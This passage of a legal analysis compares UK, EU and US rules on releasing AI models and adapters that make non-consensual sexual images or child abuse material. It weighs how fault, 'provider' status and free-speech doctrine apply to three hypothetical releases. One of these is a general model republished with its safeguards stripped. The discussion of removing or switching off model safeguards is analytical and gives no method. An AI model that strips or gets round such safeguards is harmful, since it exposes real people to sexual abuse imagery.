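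The government's answer relies partly on another case, *R v G* (2008), in which the House of Lords upheld a strict liability offence of sex with a child under 13. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice are right that the decision allows Parliament to create such offences without breaching the right to a fair trial, but it does not show that Parliament ought to do so here. The defendant in that case meant to have sex and was mistaken only about the girl's age, whereas the programmer did not mean to have any contact with a victim.

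The objection is weak for Release B. Its releaser trained a model to undress people, so it would be hard to believe that they never thought about unwilling targets, and not much of an excuse if true. The objection is stronger for the underwear programmer, and strongest for someone who re-uploads a file without knowing what it does. Parliament could have protected the re-uploader by copying into section 66I the defence it had already written for section 46A, that the supplier neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they were supplying. This would have hindered prosecutors very little, because the releasers they most want to convict know what they have released.

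## The EU ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent

The UK makes it a crime to supply an image generator, while the EU's new ban treats the generator as a product that nobody may put on the market. An authority can fine the supplier without proving that the supplier wanted anyone to be harmed. The ban is part of the AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI products in all 27 member states. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two practices to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the Act, and both additions have applied since 2 December 2026.

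### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) prohibits the same acts for systems that generate or manipulate CSAM.

The regulation's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, narrow point (ba) considerably. Recital 12 excludes cartoonish pictures and pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts do not show. It also gives try-on apps as an example of what the EU still allows, although a model that shows shoppers how underwear would look on them might be an illegal generator in the UK. Under paragraph 1b, a program that brightens an existing nude photograph is also outside the ban,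 because it neither exposes more of the body nor changes any sexual activity in the picture.

The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so it is doubtful that the ban covers someone who makes a fake nude of another person on a home computer. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish digital-rights site, concludes that it does. An authority could argue for that reading on the ground that making sexual images of somebody else is not purely personal. Alexandersson also points out that national criminal law will deal with most private users anyway.

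### Two routes to a provider's liability

The ban matters most for the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Paragraph 1a gives an authority two ways to show that a provider has broken the ban.

One way to bring a system under the ban is to show that its intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The AI Act defines that purpose by what the provider has written, including instructions, advertising and technical documents. A website that invites customers to make nude images of their classmates is an easy case. A more careful supplier is harder to catch, because the purpose must be to make images without consent. For example, whoever released Release B, the undressing model, could write on the download page that users may upload only pictures of themselves.

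The other route makes that sentence much less useful. This route applies if the system's design, training or capabilities make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if users can get that output without significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Anyone who trains a model to undress people can foresee that some users will upload pictures of others, and the model will work just as well on those pictures. A warning does not reliably prevent this. Under Recital 12, the provider of a system meant for intimate images should distribute it in a way that allows the reliable collection of consent from the person shown. Someone who releases a file that strangers run on their own computers probably could not do that.

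This second route also covers systems that nobody designed for sexual images. Most of the image editors that AI Forensics tested would undress a person on request, so the outcome was foreseeable and easy to reproduce. Providers of such editors must add safeguards or stay out of the EU market, even if very few customers misuse them. The UK's section 66I would probably not cover many of these products, because it depends on what a product appears to be for.

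The burden of proof differs too. A UK defendant has to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. In the EU, the lack of safeguards is part of the prohibition, so the authority presumably has to prove they were missing.

### Which safeguards are enough

Recital 12 suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, looking for signs of abuse, and letting people report images. No particular combination is compulsory, but the safeguards must match the state of the art and must demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself is stricter. It requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, and a recital cannot override an article.

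A provider's liability for an open-weight model depends largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. Suppose a company publishes an image model with a filter that any user can switch off in the settings. Providers must account for foreseeable ways around a safeguard that require no significant modification, so the filter would probably be inadequate on its own. But if the company kept sexual images out of the training data, and someone else later fine-tuned the model on a large collection of them, the company should not be liable for the result.

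Adapters are a difficult case because they take some effort to train but very little to load. If loading a ready-made adapter is a significant modification, the developer of the base model is not responsible for what the adapter adds. Otherwise, the developer may have to anticipate every adapter others might publish, which no developer could do. The first reading seems better because an adapter adds new weights that the developer never had a chance to test. Under that reading, the law needs another way to hold whoever released the adapter responsible.

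The recital expressly allows for open-source releases, but only in what it expects of a provider after someone circumvents the safeguards. The provider's corrective measures must be reasonable given how it released the system. A company that runs its model behind a website can block a user or install a better filter within hours, while a developer whose weights are on 10,000 private computers can do little more than publish a safer version. The recital does not clearly relax the precautions expected before release, and there is a good argument for making them stricter for open-source developers, because they cannot take the file back.

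### Fines instead of a fault element

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for an undertaking, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that large companies face the higher figure, and small and medium-sized ones the lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. Read literally, the rule sets a maximum fine of €210 for a person who earns €3,000 a year training adapters as a sideline, if they count as a small enterprise, so an order to withdraw the files might matter more to them.

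The prohibition does not require authorities to prove that a provider knew about or intended any abuse. The provider's state of mind still affects the size of the fine, because the AI Act requires authorities to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. It may also affect whether they can fine the provider at all. EU data protection law contains a similar requirement, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities could fine companies under that law only for intentional or negligent breaches. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, authorities will have to show at least negligence. That is still much easier than proving that a releaser believed someone would commit a crime, as English prosecutors must under the Serious Crime Act.

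Recital 15 leaves prosecutors free to bring criminal charges over the same conduct. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights restricts punishing a person twice for one offence, and EU courts may treat a heavy administrative fine as a criminal penalty whatever national law calls it. If a regulator fined someone for releasing a nudification tool, that person's lawyers could use the fine to resist a later prosecution for the same upload. The regulator and prosecutors would therefore have to coordinate from the start.

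### Is a file of weights an AI system?

Article 5 applies to AI systems. According to a recital in the original AI Act, a model is a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. An adapter is even further from being a system, because it needs both a base model and software to run it. On this reading, the ban does not apply to someone who posts Release A, the adapter of one named woman, or to someone who posts only the weights of Release B.

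The wording of the 2026 regulation supports this narrow reading. The article on correcting bias, which the regulation also added to the AI Act, refers to "AI systems and models", so the drafters knew how to include models when they wanted to. The best argument against the narrow reading is that recital 12 discusses open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to apply to things people download. But an open-source release can be a complete program with an interface, so the recital fits the narrow reading too.

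Alexandersson is inconsistent about whether the ban covers distributing the weights alone. Alexandersson first writes that this is not self-evident, but then writes that a developer who makes an adapter for undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system, and that uploading the file is illegal. The text of the ban better supports the first statement.

Anyone who releases a model with a ready-to-run program, or lets visitors try it in a web browser, has supplied a system. An authority might also argue that weights are effectively a system if they work as soon as a user opens them in common free software, but a court might hesitate to accept this when the fines are so large. The UK avoided the problem by defining a generator to include "information in electronic form".

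### Free uploads and commercial activity

Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means being the first to supply it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services is acting commercially, but it is much less clear that a hobbyist is. The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product law, says that occasional supplies by hobbyists are not normally commercial. It recommends considering how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are and what the supplier intends.

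By that test, a person who uploads one free adapter has probably not placed anything on the market. Many of the uploaders Hawkins and colleagues counted fit that description. The owner of an account with hundreds of models would find it harder to argue that the uploads were a hobby, especially if they accepted donations or paid requests.

The definition of putting a system into service does not mention commercial activity, but it covers only supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use or using it oneself. Most private downloaders are not deployers, so a hobbyist who supplies other hobbyists may escape both parts of the ban. Alexandersson notes that the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to the practices in Article 5, but the lack of an exemption does not make a hobbyist's activity commercial.

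People who re-upload other people's models to a different host can also argue that the ban does not cover them, because only the first supply in the EU counts as placing on the market. They look more like what the AI Act calls distributors, and Article 5 does not mention distribution. The UK offence would cover them for supplying the file, even if someone else had already supplied it.

### Removing another provider's safeguards

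The company that first published Release C, the general-purpose model, can argue that its version had adequate safeguards and that removing them was a significant technical modification. An authority would then want to pursue the releaser, but it can do so only if the releaser is also a provider.

Under an express rule in the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that employers use to select job applicants, becomes its provider. The Act has no such rule for prohibited systems, and a releaser could argue that lawmakers would have written one if they had wanted it. The releaser could also cite the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Under those guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and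 removing safeguards takes far less. But the guidelines deal with separate duties, such as documenting how a developer trained a model.

The ordinary definition of a provider probably covers the releaser, who has developed something that behaves differently from the original and published it under their own account name. If it did not, nobody would be responsible for the unprotected version. The releaser's purpose then hardly matters, because the second route applies if the model readily makes nudes of real people, even if the releaser only wanted it to stop refusing harmless requests. The EU ban could therefore apply to Release C, provided that the releaser commercially supplied a working system, whereas section 66I probably would not apply.

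### The argument over open-source liability

The European Commission published draft guidelines on both bans on the day they began to apply, and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The final version could give authorities a common approach to weights, hobbyists and modified models, but it is unlikely to settle the law. The Commission describes its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

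During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit group that studies automated systems, supported a ban because it would hold providers and deployers accountable as well as the people who share images. But it wanted lawmakers to exclude legitimate uses and define liability carefully. A carelessly drafted law would hurt open-source developers most, because they can't control copies of their models once others have downloaded them. If the law required every provider to prevent all misuse, only companies that offered their models solely through a website could comply. Researchers and small firms that rely on free models would lose them, while people who anonymously publish tools for abuse would continue to do so.

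Alexandersson adds that a tool can hardly verify whether the person in a picture has consented. A cautious provider will therefore block every realistic nude of a real person, including those that adults want to make of themselves. This is a real drawback, but a modest one compared with the harm to people who never agreed to appear in such images. The commentary also warns that users may move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad, which is a more serious problem because it concerns whether the ban will work.

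Other critics thought the rules were too narrow. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites showed 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or otherwise associated them with such deepfakes. The researchers recommended that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. Article 5 would not normally apply to gateway sites because they supply no AI system of their own.

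The audit found live manipulated images of eight members, all of them women, and gateway pages for 22. The figure of 50 also includes many search listings that remained after the content had gone or that may never have led to any. The audit is good evidence that these sites target women in politics, but weaker evidence for regulating open weights, because it did not trace which models had made the images.

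Both sides have a point, but the text of the ban does not divide responsibility very well between companies and individuals. A company that publishes a free general-purpose editor must build in safeguards against misuse it does not want, while a hobbyist who posts a sexually tagged adapter of a named woman may have no duty. A clearer rule would apply to weights and adapters, including free ones, that are intended to make these images, and would keep the safeguard duty for complete systems that businesses supply. That would cover Release A without making the developer of a base model responsible for every adapter.

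### The recast child sexual abuse directive

The EU is also preparing a criminal offence for CSAM. In June 2026, negotiators agreed on a new version of the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), published by an association of hotlines that take reports of such material, notes that the agreement still needed formal adoption on 2 December. A directive, unlike a regulation, tells member states what their own laws must achieve. Once adopted, this one will give prosecutors no new offence to charge until member states write it into national law, which commonly takes about two years.

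According to The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026), the agreement would make it a crime to design or adapt an AI system to produce CSAM, or to acquire, possess or disseminate such a system, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. Directives of this kind normally set a minimum standard, so national maximum sentences may be higher. The UK maximum under section 46A is five years.

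The ban's scope will depend largely on how closely a system must be connected with abuse. In 2025, members of the European Parliament proposed covering systems "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes, according to the European Parliament's *Fight against child sexual abuse*. The Budapest Convention uses almost the same words for hacking tools. INHOPE describes the agreed rules as covering systems "specifically" designed or adapted to produce CSAM, a test that the Convention's drafters rejected as too hard to prove. The difference may matter less for AI systems than for hacking tools, since someone who fine-tunes a model on abuse images can hardly name a lawful use for it.

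*A turning point for protecting Europe's children online*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, says that the directive targets "intent and design" and does not criminalise general-purpose or open AI. The existing directive punishes only intentional conduct, and its replacement will presumably do the same, which would protect a person who re-uploads a file without knowing what it does. But if the final text refers only to AI "systems", the argument over whether bare weights are covered will come up again, and courts tend to read criminal offences more narrowly than product rules. National legislatures could avoid that argument by naming models and adapters in their own laws.

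The new directive protects only children, so it will not help a woman whose likeness is in Release A. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise publishing fake sexual images of a person without their consent, but it does not make supplying the tool a separate offence. To convict the person who released the adapter, a prosecutor in the EU would need either a national offence aimed at such tools or proof that the releaser had helped someone else commit a crime.

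## US statutes and the limits set by free speech

In the United States, the person who posted Release A, the adapter trained on photographs of one named woman and tagged with sexual terms, is more likely to face a lawsuit than a prosecution. Most laws on supplying these tools are state laws, and most of those are civil. They must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. It is not settled how far the amendment protects a file of weights.

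### What federal law leaves out

The main federal law on fake intimate images is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online, real or realistically faked, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have needed a process for removing such images on request, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

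The Act does not apply to someone who makes a fake nude without sharing it, or to someone who supplies the means of making one. A woman who found Release A on a host could not use the removal process against it, because the file is not an image. She could use the process only after somebody posted a picture of her. Prosecutors could charge the releaser with aiding and abetting, but after *Direct Sales* and *Taamneh* they would need to show a much closer connection to a particular crime than a public upload provides.

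At least one federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would cover some tools. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025, and it would make people civilly liable for supplying a product or service primarily designed to make digital replicas of specific people without their authorisation. That describes Release A but not Release B, the model that undresses people in photographs, because its releaser had no particular person in mind. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue people who make or share such images, but not people who only supply a tool.

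### What the states prohibit

Texas has the narrowest state test. Its 2025 AI act prohibits developing or distributing an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing, or helping to produce, CSAM or unlawful deepfakes. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, by seeking civil penalties, and must first give the releaser 60 days to fix the violation. A releaser who deletes the file in that time can avoid a penalty even if hundreds of people have already copied it. Because the intent must be "sole", the releaser of Release B could also defeat the claim by naming one lawful aim, which is the defence that worried the drafters of the Budapest Convention.

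Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 mainly to protect musicians from imitations of their voices, but it protects everyone. It applies to tools "the primary purpose or function of which" is producing a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation, and the images need not be sexual. It therefore fits Release A very well, and would even cover an adapter trained on ordinary portraits and labelled only with the woman's name. But it also seems to cover a fan's adapter for putting her in a spacesuit, unless an exception such as parody applies.

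Tennessee's ELVIS Act mainly allows people to sue, but violations also appear to be crimes, because an older subsection makes them a misdemeanour. The state added a clearer criminal law in 2025, which makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. This offence is close to the one in the UK's section 46A, although "specifically designed" may be harder to prove than "made or adapted for use".

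California, by contrast, extends liability for fake sexual images to people who help make and share them. Its legislature first let people sue over such images in 2019, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025). AB 621, enacted as the California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), strengthened that law. A person is now liable if they knowingly facilitate, or "recklessly" aid or abet, making and sharing such an image, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Recklessness is easier to prove than the intent *Cox* requires in copyright cases.

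AB 621 applies its strictest rules to a "deepfake pornography service", which the California Assembly's *AB 1705* describes as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is creating digitized sexually explicit material. The operator is presumed to know that the person shown did not consent, unless it produces that person's express written consent. A notice telling users not to make images of people without permission is no defence, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. A company that provides a service the operator depends on, such as payment processing, can also be liable if it continues for 30 days after receiving adequate evidence. The maximum award to the person depicted is $50,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, according to the Daily Journal.

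These presumptions may not help a plaintiff suing someone who released an adapter, because a person who uploads a file and leaves does not obviously operate a service. She would probably have to show that this person recklessly helped somebody make and share a particular image of her. That would require tracing the image to the adapter, as prosecutors must under accessory liability, although the standard of proof in a civil case is lower.

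Minnesota's 2026 law is the broadest. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, program or service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The law also prohibits advertising such a tool. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

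The Minnesota law does not require intent or knowledge, and it has no exception for consent. Its main exemption is for tools that require "technical skill", meaning substantial skill and judgment in shaping the output. This presumably protects traditional photo editors. Release B would probably not qualify, because installing a model may take some skill but using it to undress someone in an image takes none. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), an official summary, refers to companies, but the law applies to any "person". A hobbyist who published Release B could in theory owe $100 million if 200 people downloaded it.

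| Law | Civil or criminal | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Civil | Probably covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Civil, and apparently criminal | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Tennessee CSAM software law | Criminal | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| California AB 621 | Civil | Covered if linked to a shared image | Covered if linked to a shared image | Unlikely |
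| Minnesota nudification law | Civil | Unclear | Probably covered | Covered if it undresses people on request |

It is unclear whether the Minnesota law covers Release A, because its users generate new pictures from text and there may be no original to compare with the result. The law does cover Release C, the general-purpose model republished without its safeguards, because the test is what a tool lets people do, even if that is a small part of its use.

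### San Francisco's lawsuit

Local officials had begun suing nudification sites before most of these laws existed. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in total over six months. One site's advertising suggested that men generate nudes of a woman instead of taking her on dates. The city relied on California's unfair competition law, which can make a business liable for practices that break other laws, including those on deepfake pornography and CSAM.

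By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction. The suit was therefore fairly successful at making well-known sites harder to reach, although their customers could go elsewhere. The suit is a weak precedent against people who release models or adapters. The sites made the images on their own servers and charged for them, so the city did not need to argue that supplying a tool was itself unlawful. The settlement with Briver also left the legal questions undecided.

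### The challenge to Minnesota's law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Minnesota in late July 2026, days before the nudification law took effect. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, is the sort of general-purpose tool that laws based on primary purpose would miss. xAI called the law an overbroad restriction on speech and "the tools of visual expression", according to FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company*. The US Justice Department filed in support of the challenge, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

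xAI argued that the law could cover pictures of shirtless men and people in swimwear, TechSpot reports. This reading is plausible because Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. xAI also calculated that a business whose users generated 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. The headline of Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) raised a related objection, that the law could apply to images people make of themselves.

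On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification ban while xAI's lawsuit continued. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, which suggested that it did not fear serious harm. But the judge did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex".

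MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold on 2 October while it considers xAI's appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It suggests that the judges saw some merit in the challenge, but it is unclear in which part.

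It is also unclear whom the order protects. In *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), an earlier order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota describes xAI as asking the court to bar enforcement "against xAI", and in 2025 the US Supreme Court told federal courts not to grant wider relief than the parties before them need. A hobbyist would therefore be taking a risk by relying on news reports that the whole law is on hold.

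### Is publishing weights speech?

In the 1990s, American courts began to consider whether software is speech, when the government required a licence to publish encryption programs online. In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that an encryption program's source code was expressive because cryptographers used code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that opinion. In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

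In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code could be speech between programmers but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. The ban targeted what the program did to a disc, which was not speech.

The latest appeal decision, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is less favourable to publishers. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is protected speech. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

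Under this test, the publisher has to show that its use of the code communicates ideas. A court considers the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, its purpose and what, if anything, it expresses. The judges pointed out that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that nobody has a constitutional right to do it. They also rejected a comparison between code and sheet music, because a score cannot carry out a task simply by being written.

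Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or what they communicated. It had refused the trial judge's offer to let it add those details. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, while *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal comment, called the test "a new obstacle". Both descriptions are fair, because the ruling confirms that code can be protected but requires publishers to explain what their code does and communicates.

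The US Supreme Court may settle the matter. Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned it to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response, which the state filed on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Such a request shows some interest in a case but doesn't mean the Court will hear it.

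Under the Third Circuit's test, the weights of Release A or Release B would probably count as functional. They are long lists of numbers that no human reads, and the releaser posts them for computers to run. A company publishing Release C alongside a technical paper would have a better claim to free speech protection, because researchers study open weights to learn how models work. But the company could publish the paper without the weights, and that option would weaken the argument that a ban on distributing them suppresses its ideas.

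A better argument for protecting image models is that the pictures they make, unlike printed guns, are speech. This argument does not depend on treating weights as speech. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although ink by itself expresses nothing. If a state bans a model because of the pictures it can make, it is arguably restricting those pictures. On this view, xAI could win the case even if the court rejected its argument about code.

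### What a state would have to prove

If the First Amendment applies, the result often depends on how strictly the court examines the law. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, it must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny when a law singles out speech for its content.

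Minnesota's law seems more likely to face strict scrutiny than intermediate scrutiny. To decide whether a tool is illegal, a court has to check whether its pictures show certain parts of the body, which makes the law look like a restriction on content. Minnesota could argue that the law regulates what software does to a photograph, and cite *Corley*, which applied intermediate scrutiny.

Strict scrutiny would not necessarily defeat the nudification law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied it and upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent. That law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image and who knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown had not agreed. The nudification law has no similar requirements. The state has a compelling reason to act, but its law also covers adults who make pictures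 of themselves, and a court could easily find that an exception for consent would protect victims just as well.

The state could reply that a website cannot reliably tell who has consented, and that punishing only the users is a poor alternative when so many are anonymous. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office insisted that legislatures are not "powerless to stop the tools". This is a good argument for regulating suppliers, but it does not justify holding them liable without any requirement of fault.

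In *Defense Distributed*, the company argued that New Jersey's law was too vague because it covered files that "may be used" to print a gun. The Third Circuit disagreed because a jury can decide, as a question of fact, what a file can do, whatever other uses it has. A law based on what an image model can do may therefore be clear enough, even if it is too broad.

### Imaginary children and real people

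The Supreme Court's main decision on generated sexual images is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court struck down a federal ban on images that appeared to show children in sexual situations, even if nobody had used a real child to make them. It had allowed bans on real child pornography because making it involves abusing a child, and virtual images had no such victim. The government argued that the images might encourage abusers, but the Court held that a mere tendency to encourage crime did not justify suppressing speech.

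After *Ashcroft*, Congress passed a narrower law that covers drawings and computer images of child sexual abuse if they are obscene. Broadly, obscene material is sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. Prosecutors used this law against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of generating such images with an AI model and sending some to a teenage boy. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images because the Supreme Court had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep obscene material at home. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

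These cases limit tool laws because a ban on a model is easier to defend if everything the model is meant to make is unlawful. If a model produces only images of imaginary children, *Stanley* may protect using it to make images that never leave the user's home. A state could still try to ban distributing the model, because the *Anderegg* ruling distinguishes keeping such images from producing them, but a ban on possessing the model would be vulnerable. Tennessee's CSAM software law could face this challenge.

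Releases A and B are different because their images show real people. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress could ban "morphed" images, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child, but it said that they involve the interests of real children. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man had put a girl's face on the body of an adult having sex. The Eighth Circuit, which is now hearing xAI's appeal, applied strict scrutiny and upheld his conviction because the picture harmed an identifiable child. That reasoning does not automatically extend to adults, whom the law protects less, but it shows that an image can harm a real person even if nobody touched her.

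### Helping someone commit a crime

The First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime, such as an offer to sell CSAM. If this exception applies to the release of a model or adapter, a law punishing the release would not have to pass strict scrutiny. But the release must help with some other crime, because a legislature cannot remove protection from speech simply by making the speech itself illegal.

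*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is probably the closest case. A publisher sold a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed it murdered three people. When their relatives sued, the publisher conceded for the purposes of argument that it had intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not block the claim, since help with murder is not protected merely because it takes the form of words. Without that concession, the relatives would have needed evidence of the publisher's intent, and the court distinguished a publisher that intends misuse from one that could merely foresee it.

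The Supreme Court also relied on intent in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). A federal law made it a crime to encourage illegal immigration, and a lower court had worried that the law covered ordinary advice and political argument. The Supreme Court upheld it by reading it to cover only people who intentionally solicit or facilitate particular unlawful acts.

Release A could fit this rule if making the image is a crime, as it is in Texas, and the releaser intended people to make it. In a state that prohibits only sharing, the prosecution would have to prove that the releaser intended people to share the images. The sexual tags are weaker evidence of that intent, because they suggest what the adapter was meant to make but not whether the images were meant to be shared. Release C would almost never fit, because its publisher would rarely intend to help criminals.

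### Which wording is likeliest to survive

Texas's "sole intent" test is probably the most likely to survive a court challenge, but the least useful. Tests based on primary purpose are a better compromise because they exclude general-purpose models but still apply to a tool that has one unusual lawful use. The ELVIS Act still has a problem because it covers non-sexual portraits, and the Constitution protects fans, satirists and artists much more than it protects people who publish fake nudes.

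As MultiState notes, Minnesota's law is open to a First Amendment challenge because it regulates access to software rather than unlawful conduct. It is the least likely of these laws to survive in full, although a court might uphold parts of it or read them narrowly.

The wording with the best chance of surviving a free speech challenge would combine features of several laws. It would prohibit knowingly distributing a model or adapter whose primary purpose is to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it would require the releaser to intend that use. A court could then treat the release as help with unlawful conduct, especially in a state that also prohibits making the images. If the court applied strict scrutiny instead, the requirements of purpose, lack of consent and intent would each narrow the law.

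Release A would be covered if a jury inferred the releaser's intention from its tags. Release B would probably be covered too, given what it does. A legislature could require only knowledge of the tool's primary purpose rather than intention, which would cover more people who re-upload files without caring what happens. That version might still survive strict scrutiny, but *Hansen* and *Rice* would offer it much less support.

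## Proving what the releaser knew or intended

A prosecutor can often prove that a particular account posted a file. Proving what the account's owner was thinking is harder, especially if they wrote only a title and a few tags, never spoke to a downloader and refuse to answer police questions. How much this matters depends on the offence's fault element, the mental state that must be proved, and the laws on supplying tools use at least six different ones.

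### Six fault elements

From the hardest to prove to the easiest, they are roughly:

- sole intent, as in Texas's AI act: the releaser had no aim except the unlawful one
- intention, as in section 44 of the Serious Crime Act: the releaser meant to help people make the images, whatever else they also wanted
- knowledge of design, as in section 7 of the Fraud Act: the releaser knew that the file was designed for that use
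- belief in likely use, as in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act: the releaser thought that people were likely to use the file that way
- cause to suspect, as in the section 46A defence: the releaser had information that would have made a sensible person suspicious
- the view of a reasonable person, as in section 66I: an outsider would think that the releaser supplied the file for that use

The order is approximate because a person can intend a crime without knowing of any tool designed for crime, or know that a tool was designed for crime without intending one. Someone who lends a friend a crowbar for a burglary intends the burglary, but crowbars aren't designed for burglary. Someone who sells foil-lined bags that defeat shop alarms knows what the bags are for but may not care whether anyone uses them.

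The two loosest tests, in sections 46A and 66I, also differ. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), a case against two parents accused of sending money to their son in Syria, the UK Supreme Court held that a person can have "reasonable cause to suspect" something without suspecting it, but that the court must look at the information the person had. If judges read section 46A the same way, a re-uploader who saw only a meaningless file name would have had no cause to suspect anything. Under section 66I, however, the jury considers "all the circumstances", which may include facts the re-uploader never learned.

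### Changing one fact at a time

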